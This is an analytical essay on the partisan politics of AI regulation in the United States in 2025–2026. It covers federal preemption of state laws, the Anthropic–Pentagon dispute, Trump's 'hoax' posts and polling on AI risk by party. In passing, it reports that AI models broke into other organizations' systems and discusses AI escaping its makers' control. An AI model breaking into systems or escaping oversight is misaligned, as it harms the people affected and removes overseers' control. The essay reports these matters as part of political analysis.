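The administration had less success in Minnesota, which had banned AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July 2026, and the Justice Department supported it (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI appealed. A ban like this has little to do with left-wing ideology, and many conservatives would support it.

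Legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states in 2025, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, so the administration could hardly challenge every new law in court. It needed help from Congress, where members of both parties were exploring a deal in which Republicans would accept federal safety rules and Democrats would accept limits on the states. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill along these lines. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year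 preemption of state laws* (2026).

Cruz, the Republican majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a much stronger version, according to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models would be legally required to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. Biden's order, which Republicans had called dangerous, never included such a power, so two of the Senate's most senior Republicans were considering more control over AI companies than the order had imposed.

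Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by September 29, two weeks after the president called fears of AI a hoax. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement. One unresolved question was who would run the safety tests. That spring, Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* had reported that many Democrats thought the proposed federal safeguards were weaker than existing state laws and hoped to negotiate from a stronger position after the midterms.

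### How Republicans argue with one another

Republicans who want one national rule argue that 50 sets of rules are especially hard on start-ups, which can't afford as many lawyers as Google. They also think large states can end up regulating the whole country. A company that trains one model for everybody can't easily make a separate version for California, so California's legislators affect what people in Texas can use. And they see AI as a race against China that the United States might lose if companies have to wait for regulators.

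Republicans who oppose overriding state AI laws also appeal to conservative principles. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called taking power from the states a subsidy to big technology companies, and argued that states must be able to protect children and limit data centers' demands on power and water. His proposed AI "bill of rights" for Florida failed. In Utah, the Trump administration told Republican legislators that it categorically opposed a bill on AI safety and transparency by their colleague Doug Fiefia. Fiefia complained to Politico about "an unelected federal bureaucrat" discouraging states from dealing with their own problems.

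Hawley, a conservative Republican, has been more willing to use federal power. He and Democratic colleagues introduced bills to keep AI companions away from minors and to make employers report layoffs caused by AI. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also proposed that the Energy Department test advanced models before release, including for loss of control, a central concern about AI risk.

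In *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, the political scientist Kyle Saunders sees the same division in both parties. He puts Hawley, Blackburn and the Trump ally Steve Bannon on one side of the Republican split, and Vance, Andreessen and David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, on the other. He thinks Republican critics of technology companies sound much like Democratic ones but usually want different remedies, so the two groups may find it easier to block a bill together than to pass one.

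### What Republican voters want

Trump's voters are closer to his critics on AI safeguards than on whether states should set the rules. In a poll Politico published in May 2026, only 13% of people who voted for him in 2024 wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. About three in four wanted either strict regulations or broad principles for companies to work out. But 59% of Trump voters thought the federal government should set the rules, and only 24% would leave it to the states. Among Harris voters, 51% preferred federal rules and 27% would leave it to the states.

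So Trump's voters don't clearly reject preemption, although wanting the federal government to set rules isn't quite the same as wanting to forbid state ones. Many of them would probably accept a national standard that replaced state laws with real safeguards. They would have much more reason to object to a moratorium like the one proposed in 2025, which would have stopped the states from acting and provided no federal safeguards.

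Trump's voters also disagreed according to whether they identified with his MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement.

| Trump voters' view, May 2026 | MAGA | Not MAGA |
|---|---|---|
| AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | 42% | 51% |
| The administration has done enough to keep the US ahead in AI | 55% | 43% |
| Safe, well-regulated AI matters more than beating China to it | 42% | 54% |

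People who identify with Trump's movement may have adopted his views on AI, or they may have joined partly because they already shared his views on business and China. One poll isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Even in the MAGA group, as many people prioritize safety as prioritize speed.

### Why the party took this position anyway

Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that Trump's order served industry lobbyists against the wishes of voters. A good deal of evidence suggests that donors had access and money. Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz wrote in December 2023 that their firm would support candidates who shared its views and oppose those who threatened America's technological future. Horowitz later said that he and Andreessen had discussed the Republican proposals with Trump at a dinner. Trump said on a podcast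 in June 2024 that the "tech guys" in California had given him $12 million.

Donor influence explains the fight over state laws better than it explains the repeal of Biden's order. Trump was attacking the order by the end of 2023, before most of this money arrived, and he hardly needed donors' encouragement to repeal it, since presidents of both parties routinely cancel their predecessors' orders. But few voters were asking for a ban on state AI laws, while AI companies and their investors had an obvious interest in one.

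Another explanation is that the party follows its president. Marjorie Hershey, a political scientist quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *New GOP platform reflects Trump's dramatic reshaping of the party*, thought the 2024 platform read like pieces of Trump's rally speeches and showed that he had "completely taken control of the party". This explanation fits the platform and the federal agencies, whose leaders he appoints. It fits less well for Congress, which twice failed to pass the ban he wanted on state AI laws, and for governors, who answer to their own voters and have their own laws to defend. Trump issued his December order because he could not get Republicans in Congress to agree to a ban.

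Low salience helps to explain why Republicans could take this position without risking many votes, though it can't explain why they wanted it. Saunders cites Pew polling in which AI ranked well below inflation, immigration and health care as a priority for voters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a party's voters dislike its position on AI, but only one in a hundred of those would stay home because of it. The party loses 0.5% of its voters, which a large donation could easily make up for. If one in ten would stay home, it loses 5%, which no amount of advertising is likely to replace. The losses would therefore grow quickly if more people began to vote on AI.

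Describing AI as a race with China moves the subject to defense, an issue Republicans already own. Politicians can choose this emphasis and still sincerely believe that losing the race would be dangerous. The Politico poll shows that the framing hasn't persuaded most Republican voters to give up safeguards. It is also a stronger argument for a national standard than for a weak one, since Congress could avoid a patchwork of state laws by passing a single strict rule.

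Political scientists disagree about whether voters would eventually follow their leaders on an issue like AI safeguards. Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued in 1989 that party leaders took opposing positions on race in the 1960s and voters then followed. Saunders and Alan Abramowitz think that voters also moved to whichever party matched the beliefs they already held. If voters mostly follow leaders, Republican support for AI safeguards should shrink the longer Trump opposes them. Republicans who want safeguards may instead keep that view and look for leaders who share it, such as Hawley or DeSantis, if voters mostly choose parties that match their beliefs.

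## Trump's "hoax" posts and the AI safety advocates they targeted

President Trump called fears of AI a hoax in September 2026. David Sacks, who had been his AI adviser, had spent much of the previous year saying that a well-funded network with ties to the Biden administration was spreading these fears. Some donors and former officials fit this description, but many other people who voiced these fears did not.

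### How safety groups acquired a party label

Safety groups rely heavily on rich donors, and some of the best-known donors are Democrats. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz has also given tens of millions of dollars to help elect Democrats.

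Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud, also funded AI safety research, and his companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic. He was one of the largest donors to Democrats in the 2022 midterms. He said afterward that he had given Republicans about as much, through groups that don't name their donors. If that is true, the public saw only about half of his political giving, and that half made AI safety look Democratic.

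Other donors don't fit the label. In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Nine years later, he helped fund Trump's campaign.

Staff moving between government and industry strengthened the label. Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology for President Biden's National Security Council. According to Basu, Sacks included former Biden officials in what he called a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

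This link to the Democrats owes much to timing. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, under a Democratic president, so most of the officials who then learned about advanced AI in the White House had worked for a Democrat. If a Republican had been in office, AI companies looking for that experience would have hired Republicans. Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board in February 2026, but by then Sacks had been attacking the company for months.

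Democratic politicians have not been very reliable allies of these groups. In 2024 several of the groups, along with Musk, backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required large developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Democrats in the legislature passed it, but Nancy Pelosi opposed it and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it.

### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

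In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay in which he compared advanced AI to a creature that its makers don't fully understand and said he was afraid. Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". (Regulatory capture happens when a company gets the government to write or apply rules in its favor.) He mainly blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he thought was damaging start-ups.

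The charge makes economic sense. In a hypothetical example, complying with a safety law costs every AI company $5 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $10 million. The large company might be willing to pay $5 million if the law drove its small competitors out of business.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he promised that the company's models were not politically biased and that it supported start-ups and American leadership in AI. He didn't explicitly say why he was making these assurances, but Sacks had accused Anthropic of producing "woke AI". On regulation, Amodei wrote that Anthropic preferred a national standard and had supported California's SB 53 because Congress had not passed one.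 He added that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

The exemption is a good answer to the claim that this law would crush start-ups. A company that already tests its models carefully could still gain a smaller advantage over large competitors, because it would have less to change when testing becomes compulsory. But the same is true of any company that asks the government to require what it already does, and the requirement may still be a good idea.

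### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's next big dispute with the administration was over a military contract. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

The Pentagon argued that the government should decide how its forces use what they buy, and that suppliers should not have a veto over military operations. Officials said they had no interest in illegally spying on Americans or removing humans from decisions about weapons. Amodei answered that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with data about ordinary people. He said the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

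Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to call Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers that might endanger national security, and it would keep military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Hegseth also threatened to force the company to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rule. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to the country and the other treated its model as essential.

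Anthropic did not give way by the February 27 deadline. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth applied the supply-chain label. Anthropic sued, and courts disagreed over whether to suspend the label while the case continued. Scribner (2026) reports in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* that the administration also stalled the release of the company's Mythos model.

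The Pentagon had a reasonable point about who should run military operations, but it could have canceled the contract and bought from a competitor. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that night. Security concerns alone therefore don't easily explain the label.

Trump had now publicly associated Anthropic with a political party, though none of this was about human extinction or slowing AI down. About six months later, the company's chief executive became the most prominent person calling for a slowdown.

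### The days before the posts

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"*. Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei called for slower progress, and Altman and Musk agreed. TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* reports that Amodei also wanted outside audits and coordinated international guardrails.

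On Sunday, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force and suggested that the United States could fall behind China, Stan reported.

Raw Story's *'Traitors beware'* (2026) relays that some of Trump's aides had pressed him to do the opposite and announce AI regulations in a dramatic prime-time address. If he had agreed, millions of Republicans might have heard their own leader take up AI safety that week, and listeners would have had much less reason to associate it with Democrats. Macy and colleagues' experiments suggested that a few early speakers can decide which party takes up an idea, and in this case the choice may have depended largely on Trump.

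### September 14, 2026

In *Donald Trump's High IQ Hoax*, Reese (2026) counts seven posts about AI that Trump made in almost ten hours on Monday. Reese is a hostile commentator but gives the times of most of the posts.

| Approximate time | What Trump posted |
|---|---|
| 9:58 a.m. | The only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" |
| 11:23 a.m. | The United States leads in AI "by a lot" and should not "kill the Golden Goose" |
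| 1:33 p.m. | AI "destroying Humanity" is a hoax, like the Russia investigation and both his impeachments |
| 4:30 p.m. | AI's critics are "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" |
| 4:34 p.m. | "I am the Hoax Buster", and the AI hoax is wilder than the "Global Warming Scam" |
| 4:53 p.m. | The people behind these hoaxes are "Radical Left Dumocrats" |

Trump began the day by claiming that he could handle AI. Scribner reports that Trump said his administration had already stopped AI "people" from doing bad or potentially bad things, but did not explain what he meant. Trump also said the government had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, Scribner reports. In making these claims, Trump accepted that there was something to guard against. In issue-ownership terms, he was claiming competence on a valence issue, and Democrats could have answered that they would do better.

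By the afternoon Trump was denying the danger altogether. He called AI taking over the world "no different from" the Russia investigation and his impeachments (Walker, 2026, *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*). A voter who believed him would have no reason to ask which party was better at preventing an AI takeover.

Over the day, Trump also shifted his attack from the head of an AI company to the Democrats. In the morning he mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that he said pleased only China. In the first of the late-afternoon posts, he predicted that people would soon find out whom AI's critics were working for. Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) reports that about twenty minutes later he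 named the Democrats and added, "Hopefully, the Voters have seen the light!"

The same day, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an onstage interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. The hosts of the *All-In* podcast, including Sacks, organized the event. Huang put the president on speaker in front of thousands of executives and investors. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told them, calling the whole thing a hoax. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying* reports that Huang replied, "you saw through all of that".

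Huang was more careful away from the call. Scribner (2026) reports in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* that Huang praised Coxon's "great courage" and wanted people to take whistleblowers' warnings seriously. He rejected predictions that the world would end as "not grounded in science", but thought a company should pause or pace its work if it felt out of control. A Republican who heard only the call would have missed these qualifications.

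### Why this was a strong party cue

A party cue works best when people can follow it without knowing much about the subject. Most Republican voters had probably never read anything by Amodei, but nearly all knew what Trump meant by the Russia hoax. Anyone who already believed that Democrats and hostile experts had invented that scandal could now treat AI risk the same way. Basu calls this the "partisan grammar" of Trump's movement, which for a decade has relied on talk of hoaxes, conspiracies and traitors.

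Most of the other "hoaxes" Trump listed were accusations against him. The Russia investigation examined his 2016 campaign, and his first impeachment concerned Ukraine. Climate change was the only physical danger among them. By adding AI risk to this list, he made it a question of loyalty, and a Republican who worried about AI now seemed to be siding with people who had tried to remove the president.

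The cue was also much clearer than earlier ones. When JD Vance criticized "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris in 2025, he added that he didn't mean all safety concerns should be dropped. Trump made no such qualification on September 14, and he named both the people to distrust and their party.

The posts could make concern about AI risk a stronger partisan signal even if no voter changed their mind. If worried Republican politicians kept quiet to avoid annoying the president, Democrats would make up a larger share of the people still talking about the danger.

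Trump cannot always dismiss an issue by calling it a hoax. Basu notes that he has also used the word for the high cost of living and the files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. Republicans in Congress kept pressing for the files anyway. In November 2025 Trump dropped his opposition, and the House voted 427 to 1 to release them. Many of his supporters had cared about the files for years, while few had strong views about AI, so they may be easier to sway on AI. People who have lost work to AI or live next to a data center may be harder to persuade.

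### Whether the warnings are self-interested

Skeptics have long complained that the people warning about AI gain from the alarm. Companies that say their product could destroy the world are also advertising how powerful it is. Huang made a similar point about computer security the week before Trump's posts: "What better way to create demand than to create a problem". On this view, companies frighten customers into buying protection and governments into writing rules that only rich companies can follow.

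Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks had already said that the rules would help Anthropic and hurt its competitors. The two complaints are hard to reconcile, because the same rules can't both ruin Anthropic and make it richer. Trump's question can even support the warnings, since people who ask for rules that would cost them a fortune may well believe what they say.

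Self-interest also explains some of the warnings much better than others. It could explain why Amodei wants rules, but not why Coxon would give up a job at Anthropic to accuse it of recklessness. It doesn't readily explain warnings from academic researchers who have little to sell, either. Huang has an interest too, because a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales. Listeners who ignored everyone with money at stake would have to ignore both him and Amodei.

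Sacks also argued that Altman and Amodei could simply slow down without regulation. Whether they do is a fair test of sincerity, up to a point, but a company that slows alone may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't, and the dangerous model gets built anyway. Each company might therefore prefer a rule that binds them all over either racing or stopping alone. A company could want regulation for this reason without acting in bad faith.

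### Whether the timing was political

In early September, Sacks and his fellow podcast hosts suggested that the spreading warnings were a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI. Companies that charge for access to their models lose business when anyone can download a similar model for free, so they would gain from rules that made free models harder to release. Democrats would gain a frightening new issue to use against a president who opposed regulation.

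Coxon resigned exactly eight weeks before the midterms. Americans hold federal elections every two years, so a warning that came at a random time would have about an 8% chance (8 weeks in 104) of arriving in the last eight weeks before one. There have been so many warnings that it is not suspicious for one to arrive that close to an election. Researchers issued the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023, nowhere near an election, and some of them had been warning for much longer.

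Events can explain the timing of the warnings about as well as politics can. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organizations' systems, which gave people who were already worried a new reason to speak. Some campaigners were spending money on the midterms and surely welcomed the attention, but that doesn't show that anybody arranged the warnings, and Musk would have been an unlikely participant in a Democratic plot.

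### The race with China

The argument about competition with China is the skeptics' most serious because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Its proponents think the country that leads in AI will have the stronger economy and military, perhaps permanently. As Trump put it, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Proponents consider an American slowdown itself dangerous, since China's government would keep going and end up with the most powerful systems. Trump also claimed that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had promised not to hold AI back, though Stan notes that Trump gave no source.

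The effect of a slowdown on American companies depends on the size of their lead over China. A six-month pause that China ignored would leave them three months ahead if they started with a nine-month lead, but two months behind if they started with a four-month lead. People who favor the race therefore have good reason to want to know how a slowdown would bind China before they agree to one.

Amodei responded by asking for international guardrails as well as a slowdown at home. In China's initial response that Monday, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticized the calls to slow down and said that "fear-mongering" would disrupt the global governance of AI. His comments support the skeptics' doubt that China would join a pause. They also count against Trump's claim that China was happy about the campaign for one, because a government hoping for an American slowdown would have had little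 reason to complain.

The deeper disagreement is over whether the country that builds the most powerful AI will control it. The race argument assumes it will. People who fear loss of control doubt this, and think an AI that escaped its American makers would be as bad for Americans as one that escaped from a Chinese laboratory. The more likely someone thinks loss of control is, the more of America's lead they should be willing to give up for more testing. Members of either party can hold either view.

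Safety advocates also doubt that the administration has been consistent. Anthropic, which Trump accused of helping China, refuses to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies and wants strict limits on exports of advanced chips. Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China one of its more powerful chips. Supporters reply that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

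### Who followed the line and who did not

Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed the president, but within four days more than a dozen Republican lawmakers had told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). That is only about 5% of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, but it is a minimum, because reporters seldom reach every member and lawmakers often stay silent when they disagree with a president of their own party.

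Other Republicans rejected the warnings for reasons closer to Sacks's than to Trump's. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes members of Congress who dismissed the talk of apocalypse as a money grab. They seemed to trust the technology but deeply distrust the largest companies that make it. This view leaves more room for regulation than calling the danger a hoax, because a legislator who thinks AI companies are greedy and dishonest may still vote to restrain them.

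Senator Josh Hawley went furthest. The day after the posts, he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). In early October, Politico reported that Hawley's "populist push" against AI was exposing a split among Republicans, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026).

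Blumenthal's work with Hawley made it harder for listeners to treat Democrats' call for Congress to act as purely Democratic. Newt Gingrich and Nancy Pelosi tried something similar in a 2008 advertisement on climate change, but Gingrich disowned it once it became a problem for him in a Republican primary. Hawley could face the same pressure if he ran for president.

The dissent didn't produce a law. On September 15, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive while Trump remained opposed to regulation. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) contrasted the industry's urgent warnings with inaction in Washington. The Senate's bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month. Republican leaders could let their members voice concern about AI without holding a vote that would force those members to choose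 between that concern and the president.

### Trump's message a week later

Trump returned to the subject on September 21 and relied more heavily on the comparison with climate change. He wrote that the people who now said AI would kill everyone were the "same people" who had predicted that global warming would do so within twelve years. The claim is wrong about many of the best-known people warning about AI, such as Amodei and Hinton, who are known for their work on AI. A voter who accepts it doesn't need to judge the evidence about AI, because the people presenting that evidence have supposedly been wrong before.

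In the same post, Trump partly returned to his claim that he could handle AI. "We will be careful," he wrote, adding that the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies would "rein things in if we have to", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). But he promised that he would "only encourage" AI, which he now sometimes called "super intelligence".

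Republicans who worry about AI can quote this, since the president has at least said that the government may need to step in. But it offers little to people who fear losing control of AI, because prosecutors usually act after somebody has broken a law and could do nothing about an AI that had already escaped.

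## What Republican and Democratic voters think of AI risk

President Trump wanted voters to treat fears about AI as a hoax, but most Republicans polled that September still took the danger seriously. Democrats usually worried more, though how much more depended on the question. The partisan gap ranged from 1 point to nearly 30 in polls from 2025 and 2026.

### Worry in general

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats who felt more concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. The Republican share fell by 9 points after 2023, to 50%, which implies that it was about 13 points higher than the Democratic share in 2023.

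The change of president may explain some of the Republican drop, since Republicans could expect Trump to handle AI better than Biden did. It explains less about Democrats, whose worry rose 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while Biden was president. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a more likely cause of that rise.

By 2026 Democrats were more concerned about AI than Republicans on many measures, mainly because more of them were strongly worried. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, measured how concerned people were about AI.

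| Concern about AI, March 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 49% | 28% |
| Somewhat concerned | 40% | 50% |
| Not so concerned | 7% | 10% |
| Not concerned at all | 4% | 10% |

The partisan gap is 21 points if we count only people who were very concerned, but 11 points if we add those who were somewhat concerned. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), which used a similarly broad measure, 85% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society.

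One reason listeners take worry about AI as a sign of party may be that people who bring up the subject unprompted are probably more worried than average, and the most worried people are more likely to be Democrats. If the parties were the same size, Democrats would make up 64% of the very concerned people in Quinnipiac's poll, excluding independents, compared with 53% of everyone who was at least somewhat concerned.

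On some questions, men and women differed more than Democrats and Republicans did. In a Quinnipiac poll, women were 12 points more likely than men to say AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, while Democrats were 7 points more likely than Republicans to say so.

Even a party's basic attitude to AI can depend on which answers a pollster offers. In an NBC News poll that The Greek Courier (2026) reprinted, 33% of Republicans viewed AI positively in early March, 33% viewed it negatively, and the other third were neutral or had no view. Seven weeks later, 53% of Republicans had a favorable view, according to Fox News' *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026). I think it's more likely that Fox's question left less room for a neutral answer than that Republicans warmed to AI so quickly. Most Democrats viewed AI negatively in both polls.

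### Extinction and loss of control

Republican and Democratic voters differ less about extinction than about how worried they are about AI in general. In April 2025, 56% of Americans told Eichen and colleagues that AI would threaten humanity's future, and Democrats were 7 points more likely than Republicans to say so. In a September 2026 Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, 63% saw a real possibility that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). In the same poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters thought the chance was at least moderate (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

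Landymore reports that 17% of Americans were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, and that Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to think so. The wide partisan gap in strong worry may therefore come largely from other fears. In Quinnipiac's March poll, for example, 78% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

In Politico's poll, only 26% of respondents thought AI leaders' warnings about extinction were a marketing stunt.

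The share of Americans who seem to fear extinction varies a great deal with the wording, as three polls from 2026 show.

| Source | What pollsters asked | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* | Whether human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Goddard, on Politico's poll | Whether there is a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
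| Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September | Whether they are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

These figures are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten could be concerned about it and call it a real possibility, but wouldn't call it likely.

People who expect extinction don't necessarily vote on it, either. In the June poll of 3,008 registered voters that Jain describes, 25% thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues, while only about 2% thought it was likely and ranked AI that high.

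People also worry more about misuse of AI than about loss of control. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. A politician could respond to the more common fear by proposing tougher policing of hackers and terrorists, which Republicans find easier to support than rules for companies.

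### What voters want the government to do

Large majorities of both parties want AI regulation to put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose this priority (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Age divided voters more than party did, with 66% of those under 30 and 88% of those 65 and over choosing to protect the public.

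In late September the polling center AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About as many adults wanted the government to protect workers. But Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to think that AI was developing too quickly.

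The gaps between Republicans and Democrats on other questions were very different in size. The Annenberg figures come from a June and July survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| View | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the public should come before innovation | Balara | 83% | 77% | 6 |
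| The government should strictly regulate AI | Eichen and colleagues | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| Developers should pause | Landymore | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | 14 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University | 88% | 59% | 29 |

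The gap between Republican and Democratic voters is small when they choose a general goal and larger when they judge what the government has done. Part of the reason must be that Trump was president in 2026. A Republican who wants strict rules may not want to criticize him, while a Democrat with no particular view on AI may be glad to.

Pew's polling on confidence in the government supports this explanation, because the party out of power was more skeptical under two different presidents. In 2024, with Biden in office, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

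Party may matter even less to support for strict regulation than the 12-point gap suggests. Eichen and colleagues found that party had no significant effect after controlling for ideology, age, income and other traits. The parties can still differ because Republicans are more likely than Democrats to be conservative, and conservatives may dislike regulation.

### When caution could mean falling behind China

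Republicans are more reluctant to slow down AI when a question mentions other countries. In the Fox poll from May, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. This split resembles the old dispute over climate treaties.

Fox had asked about the race more directly in December 2025. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But someone could choose careful development while assuming the United States would stay ahead anyway.

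Politico's September poll asked explicitly whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Goddard reports that the public was split and that Trump voters were especially keen to keep the lead. When asked separately about a pause, 40% of Trump voters and 28% of Harris voters wanted to keep building powerful AI for its possible benefits. Even among Trump voters, slightly more favored a pause than favored continuing.

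*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports the same pattern in the AP-NORC poll. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to stress economic growth and competition with countries like China, while Democrats were more likely to stress environmental harm. A candidate who promises to keep AI under human control could therefore appeal to voters in both parties, but could lose many Republicans by proposing a treaty to achieve it.

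### How voters see the companies

Republicans have come to like most AI companies more than Democrats do. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* reports on a reputation ranking of 100 well-known companies. OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X.

Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of Anthropic differed by only 1 point, and the company ranked 15th overall, compared with 68th for OpenAI. The small gap is surprising because Trump had attacked Anthropic as left-wing during its dispute with the Pentagon. If Republicans had adopted his view, they should have rated it much lower than Democrats did. Some Republicans may not have heard about the dispute, and others may have liked the company for refusing to help with mass surveillance of Americans.

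These scores are a poor measure of concern about AI risk. The leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic have warned about the dangers of AI, but Republicans and Democrats disagree only about OpenAI. People can also like a company because its products are useful, or dislike it because they expect it to take their jobs. According to Axios, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages.

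### Before and after September 14

None of the available poll comparisons shows a large move toward Trump's position after his posts, but they are a rough test of whether the posts changed Republicans' minds. An ideal test would have asked similar samples the same question just before and just after September 14, and reported the answers by party.

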